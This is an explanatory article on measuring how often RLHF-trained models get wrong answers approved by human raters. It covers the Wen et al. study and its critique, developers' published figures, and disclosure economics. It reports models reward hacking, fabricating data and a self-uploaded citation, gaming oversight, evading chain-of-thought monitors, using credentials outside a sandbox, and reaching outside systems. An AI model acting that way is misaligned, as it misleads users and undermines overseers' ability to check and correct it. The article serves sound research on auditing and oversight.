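# Why AI developers may resist measuring how often their models mislead human evaluators, and which rules could require it

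## What an evaluator-deception audit measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. The developer, the company that builds a model, pays people to rate samples of its output or collects ratings from users, then trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. When raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, this training also rewards wrong answers that look right.

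An evaluator-deception audit measures how often human evaluators accept wrong outputs as right, and how training changed that rate. A human evaluator, or rater, is a person whose judgment of a model's output helps train or test the model. "Deception" here means that the rater was misled, whether or not the model intended it.

### How human judgments enter training

A new model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides RLHF into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reward modelling, raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. In policy optimization, the first model writes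 new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model towards answers that score well. A simpler variant, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between the correctness of an output, the verdict of a rater working under time pressure, and the score that training uses in place of that verdict. The developer cares about correctness, but the training algorithm receives only the score. If raters favour confident prose, the reward model learns that preference from their choices, and the algorithm pushes the language model towards confident prose whether or not the content is right. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model does well on a proxy while doing worse on what the proxy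 stands for.

Raters do have such weaknesses. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data from the developer Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's existing beliefs.

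Raters also make plain mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) fitted a reward model to two public preference datasets and then reversed every label that the reward model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. Models trained on the reversed labels won 55.7% of their comparisons instead of 51.0% on the first dataset, and 60.2% instead of 59.4% on the second. That suggests the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled, although a reward model's disagreement is weak evidence that any particular rater was wrong.

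### How an audit works

To measure the gap between approval and correctness, an auditor needs a verdict on each output from a more reliable method than the evaluator's own judgment, such as review by experts with no time limit or, for a computer program, a large set of tests. This verdict is usually called a gold label.

The auditor first puts the same questions to the versions of the model from before and after RLHF, and obtains a gold label for every answer. Labelling is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as correct. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates examined 300 solutions to science problems by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing how an automated auditor had classified them. They judged that 45.9% of the mathematics solutions and 26.5% of the physics solutions had taken an invalid shortcut. These are not typical rates,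 because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions. A gold label that checks only the final answer would miss every shortcut that reached the correct answer.

The gold label must also answer the same question that the raters are asked. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 cases in which an AI judge had apparently flagged a sound answer as faulty. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error of a kind the label did not cover. In two the label was wrong, one was unclear, and none was a genuine false alarm. An auditor who skips this kind of re-check risks blaming the raters or the model for faults in the gold labels.

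Next, raters judge the same answers under a realistic time limit, ideally the one the developer's own raters work under. With unlimited time and good tools, their verdicts would move towards the gold labels, leaving little to measure, while with only a few seconds they would be guessing. Raters should not know which version of the model wrote an answer, and no rater should see the same question twice.

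The auditor then computes the false approval rate for each version:

False approval rate = wrong outputs that raters approve ÷ all wrong outputs

Consider a developer that samples 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 answers to the same questions after it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 180 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 60 | 81 |
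| False approval rate | 30% | 45% |
| Approved wrong answers as a share of all answers | 6% | 8.1% |

The model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 82%. Yet a user who relies on raters' approval to filter answers is now worse off, because more wrong answers get through than before. An accuracy score alone would have shown only the improvement. The result is awkward for this imaginary company (the "example developer" from here on) to publish, and the company could easily avoid measuring it.

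The same data can also yield a much lower number. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use "misjudgment" for the share of wrong answers that people accept, which is the false approval rate, and "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the example developer's raters approve 90% of the right answers. After training, they approve 738 right answers and 81 wrong ones, so false trust is 81 out of 819, or 9.9%, while the false approval rate is 45%. Both figures accurately describe the same verdicts. But false trust falls whenever the model gets more accurate, even if raters become no better at catching its errors, so it is a poor guide to whether training has made the errors harder to catch.

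### Why the change matters more than the level

A rate of 45% would not by itself show that training had taught the model to get errors past people, because people miss errors anyway. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. No training process had shaped these mistakes to escape notice. The experts caught 44% of them, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

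Palod and colleagues found something similar when they showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answer but no explanation. The participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers, even without an argument to persuade them, because they could not tell that those answers were wrong.

How often a model misleads evaluators depends on the difficulty of the questions, the skill of the raters and the time they had, as well as on what the model learned. Comparing the model with its earlier version, on the same questions and under the same conditions, holds most of the other factors constant.

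The rate can rise even if the model has learned nothing about raters, because training may remove the obvious errors first and leave a harder set. The example developer can limit how much of the rise this explains. If training had only corrected 20 errors, all of which raters used to catch, and had introduced no new ones, then 60 of the remaining 180 wrong answers would pass, or 33%. The actual figure is 45%, so on that assumption most of the rise needs another explanation. Wen and colleagues deal with the problem by computing the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. An auditor could report both that rate and the rate for all wrong answers.

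### Neighbouring problems with different numbers

The false approval rate is easy to confuse with the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model states invented things as fact, whether or not anyone is fooled. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked freely downloadable models 900 questions about law, science and medicine and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after the base model, including RLHF) to 56.7% after it. No human rater judged whether the citations were convincing. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without labels showing which were real. It favoured the post-trained output 86% of the time because that output cited more, as a grader who counted sources without checking them would. On whether reward hacking is the cause, Naboulsi concludes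 "possibly, but not proven", since models that simply obey a request for sources could produce the same pattern.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing or flattering instead of answering accurately. Researchers usually measure it by challenging the model's answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures one form as the share of challenges to a correct answer after which the model switches to a wrong one. That rate is calculated over challenges to correct answers, whereas the false approval rate is calculated over wrong answers. Sycophancy and false approval overlap, because agreeing with a rater's mistaken opinion is one way to win approval for an error. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement. Sycophancy can also come with much lower accuracy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared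 two model versions on questions that rested on a misconception, and the more sycophantic version was more validating in 90% of comparisons but more accurate in only 23%. A sycophancy test would not detect a model fooling a rater who has expressed no opinion.

An audit of outputs and verdicts contains no evidence about whether a model is lying, because lying requires a difference between what the model believes and what it reports. Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry" for misleading behaviour that the developer did not intend, and they tested whether a probe built to detect the intended kind would find it. The probe, which reads a model's internal activity, had separated good programs from bad almost perfectly (scoring 99.3%, where chance is 50%) in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the models that Wen and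 colleagues had trained with ordinary RLHF. A developer therefore cannot assume that a lie detector of this kind can replace an audit.

Finally, developers use automated monitors, often other AI models, to look for misconduct. People may still notice misconduct that a monitor misses. Wen and colleagues describe a summarising system that scored highly on an automatic measure of word overlap with summaries that were barely readable. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which a model trained in 80 exploitable environments also behaved badly well outside them, yet an automated behavioural audit rated it overall as aligned as it had been at the start. Neither result measures how often a human rater would approve a wrong answer.

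### The founding experiment

Wen and colleagues posted their study in 2024, and a version appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The study covered two tasks and took 150 hours of human evaluation.

In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which three to five readers with no time limit had settled each correct answer. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Each passage was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so few raters can have read all of it.

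The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The gold label came from a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

The researchers trained a Llama 2 model for the reading task and a DeepSeek model for programming, each with about seven billion parameters. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated what the raters did in a pilot study. Raters stated their confidence on a five-step scale, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which version of the model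 they were judging.

| Setting | False approval rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The study's abstract gives the rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%.

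Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points. Carelessness among raters does not seem to explain the gap. They used their full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the averages were not driven by a few gullible people.

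The raters' comments suggest why they missed errors. On the reading task, the model's fabricated evidence before RLHF was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments would start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. After RLHF, the fabricated evidence was more relevant and the arguments were consistent. On the programming task, the model trained with RLHF wrote denser code that was harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests, which wrong programs passed. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

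In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness, using gold labels as the training signal. The false approval rate rose far less, and accuracy improved. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the reward was flawed in a realistic way. They posted the critique on the LessWrong forum in December 2025 and presented a version at ICLR in 2026. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but disagree that this experiment shows models misleading people under standard practice.

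They had set out to build on the study, and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found the cause in the code, which cut the stories so short during training that, by another AI model's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. A model given such a story can do little except guess and argue well. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it had no means of rewarding truth over plausibility.

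Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one setting, the reading task with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they truncated the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward hacking, which they had defined as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This fits badly with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text, because the choice of model or the wording of the prompts evidently mattered too. They see the result as a sign of how fragile the original finding is.

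In the programming setting, they found milder truncation, which affected about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight cap on output length that may have encouraged dense code. They did not re-run that setting, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that they had meant the reward to be flawed because real supervision is flawed. They argued that a rater with little time cannot check every answer against a long document, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates this. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power that the largest laboratories have for long texts. They granted that intention is a matter of degree, but said they had never prompted or rewarded the model to mislead people and stood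 by their conclusion.

The reply is persuasive about intent but less so about realism, because even a hurried rater sees some of the passage, while the reward model saw none. The critique did not repeat the human study, so it leaves the central quantity unmeasured: whether raters would have accepted a larger share of the repaired model's remaining errors. The repaired model became much more accurate, but the example developer's model also became more accurate. The dispute does show that the result depends heavily on details of the training process, such as how much text the reward model receives. An academic experiment therefore can't establish a commercial model's false approval rate. Someone with access to that model and its earlier version has to measure it.

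### Human studies on newer models

Later studies have made similar measurements but have not repeated this one. Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop in a simulated marketplace with advice from Llama 3 models. Participants rated the advice immediately, and again after learning whether the product met their needs. The model trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards, and its regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. Its initial ratings clearly overstated how much it helped buyers. A second model, trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account, scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%. But the preferences used in training came from an AI judge instead of people, and the human study compared two training methods instead of one model before and after training.

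The study by Palod and colleagues used answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 54.0% when they also saw the working, and 58.0% when they instead saw an explanation arguing that the answer was right. With arguments on both sides, they accepted 46.9%. Each condition had only about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points from the 54.2% rate could easily be chance. The study also has no baseline from before R1's training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to these rates.

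## What developers measure and publish now

A developer is well placed to run an evaluator-deception audit on its own models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, already publish figures on sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Most appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. None of the figures discussed below is a false approval rate for human evaluators in production training. Either company may have such a rate internally, and their publications don't show what Google, Meta or xAI measure.

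### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had used users' approval in training and why its checks had missed this behaviour.

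OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift towards sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

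Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. In these tests the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also spend time with each new model. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

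OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Testers were uneasy about the update, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please people will also do well when people rate it. OpenAI needed something closer to a gold label to catch the problem. It was already extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a release.

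OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version in full, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of each update. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised changes to training techniques and system prompts.

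OpenAI appears to have followed through on part of this. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances, and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has separate sections on hallucinations and deception. But OpenAI had not promised to check how often users approve wrong answers.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic tests for reward hacking by giving its models coding problems that are impossible to solve as stated. Any program that appears to succeed must have cheated, so the impossibility of the task serves as the gold label. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the model's hack rate on these problems was 37.5%, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45.0% and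 37.5%. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, when the prompt discouraged hacking, the rate was 3.8% for Mythos Preview and 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

These hack rates come from automated tests, which don't require the model to convince a person. A crude trick that any programmer would spot counts the same as one that would get past an expert reviewer. Lower rates are a good sign about the model's behavior, but they don't show whether people find its remaining errors easier or harder to catch.

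Other tests come closer to what a user sees. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI checked the model's behaviour on a sample that resembled real user traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, reports in *GPT 5.5* that overconfident answers became more common, while the model less often presented partial answers as complete or fabricated the results of tools. OpenAI thought that false positives might explain some of the differences and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a company without time to examine the flaws in its test has to assume the worst. Re-checking the flagged cases, as an audit would need to do for its gold labels, could show whether false positives explain the differences.

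Both companies also examine whether a model reports its own work honestly. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. OpenAI released its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). By contrast, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists among the main findings of their system card that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

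A user who reads that a job is finished, with no mention of the obstacle, may well accept incomplete work. But neither company's finding covers whether users accepted the work, so neither gives a false approval rate. A model that often omits obstacles might have a lower false approval rate than one that rarely does, if users catch most of the first model's omissions and miss nearly all of the second's.

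Anthropic has also documented how Mythos 5 failed in the company's own daily work, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the card, counts 886 real sessions and six recurring patterns of failure. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic's staff were presumably the people at risk of being misled. If the company also recorded which guesses they believed, it has much of what it needs to calculate a false approval rate among users, though not among the raters whose judgments train the model.

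*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the flags came from a monitor that reads this reasoning, some of the fall could reflect weaker detection. OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other alignment tests also favour Astra.

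The Astra card also covers "oversight gaming", which sounds much like misleading an evaluator. OpenAI defines this as a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and then acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result should mean. OpenAI looks for this in the chain of thought, so the check would miss a model that had picked up a persuasive style in training without reasoning about its graders.

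In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes an August 2025 exercise in which the two companies ran simulated scenarios on each other's public models. The Claude models were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of uncertain questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial and did not accurately reflect behaviour in commercial products.

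| Published result | Who could be misled | What stands in for a gold label | Denominator | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate, Claude Mythos Preview | Automated tests | The problem has no honest solution | Impossible coding problems | Anthropic |
| Behaviour on realistic traffic, GPT-5.5 | Users | OpenAI's flags, with possible false positives | Sample resembling user traffic | OpenAI |
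| Unreported flaws in code, Claude Opus 4.8 | Users | Whether the code is flawed | None in the headline finding | Anthropic |
| Failures in daily use, Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's own review | 886 sessions | Anthropic |
| Serious misalignment flags, GPT-6 Astra | Users or the developer | None beyond the flag itself | More than 54,000 simulated tasks | OpenAI |
| Omitted obstacles, GPT-6.2 | Users | An obstacle the model knew about | None in the headline finding | OpenAI |
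| Sycophancy in the joint tests | Simulated users | The testing company's assessment | Simulated scenarios | OpenAI and Anthropic, on each other's models |

None of these results includes both a human evaluator's verdict on an answer and a gold label for the same answer. So the example developer could publish every kind of figure in the table without learning that its raters approve 45% of wrong answers.

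### Bad news that companies published anyway

Developers publish some embarrassing results, so a general habit of withholding them can't explain the missing rate. Among the six most important points in its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI included that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates were low. The Astra card's opening summary includes the decline in monitorability. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credited the company with disclosing in its launch material that Astra had attempted to evade oversight, but pointed out that it was selling a model with a problem it had not solved.

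In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations, as The Next Web reports. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged "increased uncertainty" in light of such incidents.

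OpenAI has since adopted a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents that the company disclosed with it. In one, a model failed to find earnings figures for a California county, so it invented them and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. In another, an agent found the right answers to a question about lakes but could not supply the web citation that the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited itself. Either output could fool a person who checks only whether a source is there, but single cases don't show how often people would be fooled.

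The most striking numbers developers publish often describe a model they are replacing. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that in a new test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A few days later, it added a caution to the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic's tests of whether models break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, follow the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in which the sandbox was deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A bad figure for an old model does a company less harm when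 it makes the new one look better.

Developers do publish some bad results. In its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 findings, OpenAI reported that a new model did worse than an older one. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which the company says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A general refusal to publish bad results is therefore a poor explanation for the missing figure on how often models mislead human evaluators. If developers are resisting this measurement, the reason must be more specific to it.

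Companies still choose which tests to run and how much to report. Mowshowitz found the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and proposed that every developer run all the tests that any developer runs. Under that proposal, if one developer published a false approval rate, the others would have to do the same, but none would have to until one did.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

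In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside examiners who work inside an AI company. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could be well placed to run an evaluator-deception audit if the company gave them earlier versions of the model and let them see how its raters work.

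Outsiders have examined both companies' models since then. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. The GPT-6.2 card includes the institute's findings on misalignment. This kind of testing doesn't require a permanent place inside the company, so it doesn't show that either company has carried out its pledge.

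METR also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives the estimate as about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. He used it to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considered the two reasonably close in capability. A false approval rate from an embedded evaluator could similarly give critics outside evidence to challenge a company's claims that its model is honest.

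On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could ask how often raters approve wrong answers. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could decline to measure this without breaking any law.

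### Four explanations for the missing rate

The simplest explanation for the lack of published figures is that nobody has measured how often models mislead human evaluators. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports this. The company knew about the risk of sycophancy and had plenty of data on what users approved of, but it had no test for sycophancy at release. The reason may only have been that it had other things to test. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and an oversight is less embarrassing to admit than a decision not to test for sycophancy.

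A company might instead have measured the rate and withheld it, which an outsider could not distinguish from not having measured it. Developers keep some findings about their models private. Engadget reports that OpenAI was disclosing worrying behaviour less often than it would have liked, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report. Neither example is known to involve human evaluators.

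Developers may also think that they would learn little from the rate. OpenAI retired two tests for this reason in the Astra card. The tests measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material, and recent models had come close to the maximum score. A developer could argue that human approval is only one of many reward signals, and that rewards for correct answers shape the model more. The GPT-4o update is evidence against relying on that argument. OpenAI said that a new signal based on user approval had helped to upset a balance that the other signals had maintained.

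Finally, developers may believe their existing tests are sufficient. Tests for reward hacking can catch a model that cheats an automated check, and tests of candour can catch one that hides a flaw it has detected. Neither would catch an error that both the model and the raters miss. Artificial tests are also less reliable if models increasingly detect signs that they are being evaluated. An evaluator-deception audit could partly avoid this problem by using answers to real users' questions, which contain fewer such signs.

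To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know whether the developer has raters' verdicts and gold labels for the same answers. A developer cannot have calculated the rate without gold labels, but one that has both could do so with little extra work and would then have to decide whether to publish the result.

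## Reputation: why a company might measure the rate and keep it private

A developer that knows how often its raters approve wrong answers might keep the figure private to protect its reputation. This assumes that a bad figure would drive away customers or investors, and that outsiders who see no figure can't tell whether the company is hiding a bad one or never measured it. It also assumes that rivals don't have to publish theirs, so the company would be the only one harmed.

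Economists have studied the choice between disclosing and withholding information since around 1980, using sellers of apples, used cars and shares as examples. They first found that withholding information should not benefit the seller.

### Why silence ought to backfire

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six. So he does best to state the true number, even when it is low and even if he has no competitors.

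Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot falsify them. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure of Product Quality under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, sets it out step by step. If firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and none of them discloses, buyers expect the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The remaining firms average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too. The cut-off keeps halving until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

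On this reasoning, the example developer should publish its 45% false approval rate, because customers who knew it had a figure would otherwise suspect a far worse one. But the reasoning holds only if customers know that the figure exists. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves it to others to explore the case where the buyer can't.

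### When buyers do not know whether a firm has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. His answer, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain it in *Random Disclosure Costs*, is that a manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing. Golding had already applied the same idea to product tests. Some tests are inconclusive, and a firm with a bad result can always claim that it never ran a test.

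A small example shows how much bad news stays hidden. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning that raters catch more of an AI model's errors. Each firm has tested its product with probability p. Buyers know p but not which firms have tested, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm that has tested may publish the true result or say nothing.

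Firms will publish results above some threshold, x, and hide results below it. To find x, start with the silent firms. Untested firms make up a share 1 − p of all firms, and their average quality is 1/2. Firms hiding a result make up a share p·x, because a fraction x of the tested firms fall below the threshold, and their average quality is x/2. The average quality of all silent firms is therefore:

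[(1 − p)·1/2 + p·x·x/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·x]

A silent firm receives this average, while a firm that publishes receives its true quality. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so the average must equal x. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

When p is 0.5, x is about 0.41. Among 1,000 firms, the 500 untested ones average 0.5. About 207 of the 500 tested firms fall below 0.41, and these average about 0.21. Together, the 707 silent firms average about 0.41, which matches the threshold.

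| Probability that a firm has tested (p) | Threshold (x) | Tested firms that hide their result | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When buyers think testing is rare, a firm loses little by staying silent. At p = 0.1, they value a silent firm at 0.49, barely below the 0.5 they would expect if nobody had tested. As p approaches 1, buyers increasingly take silence as a sign of a bad result, and Grossman and Milgrom's finding holds again. AI developers are probably nearer the top of the table, where p is low. OpenAI has admitted that it released an update to GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy, so a customer could easily believe that it hasn't measured its false approval rate either.

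Some US health insurers have measured their quality and kept the results private. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes research by Jin on health maintenance organizations, a type of US health insurer. Only about half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national accreditation body. Some had reported their data to that body but explicitly told it not to publish their results, so the cost of measurement can't explain why they didn't disclose. The insurers that disclosed had better scores on average, as Dye's model would predict, but the two groups' scores overlapped.

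### Why a secret test still pays

In Dye's model, a firm has a reason to hide a bad result but no reason to avoid testing. At p = 0.5, an untested firm receives 0.41. A firm that tests in secret can stay silent about a bad result and still receive 0.41, or publish a good result and receive an amount equal to its true quality. It receives 0.59 on average, so the test is worth 0.17 before its cost. At p = 0.9, the test is worth 0.29, because buyers' suspicion hurts an untested firm more.

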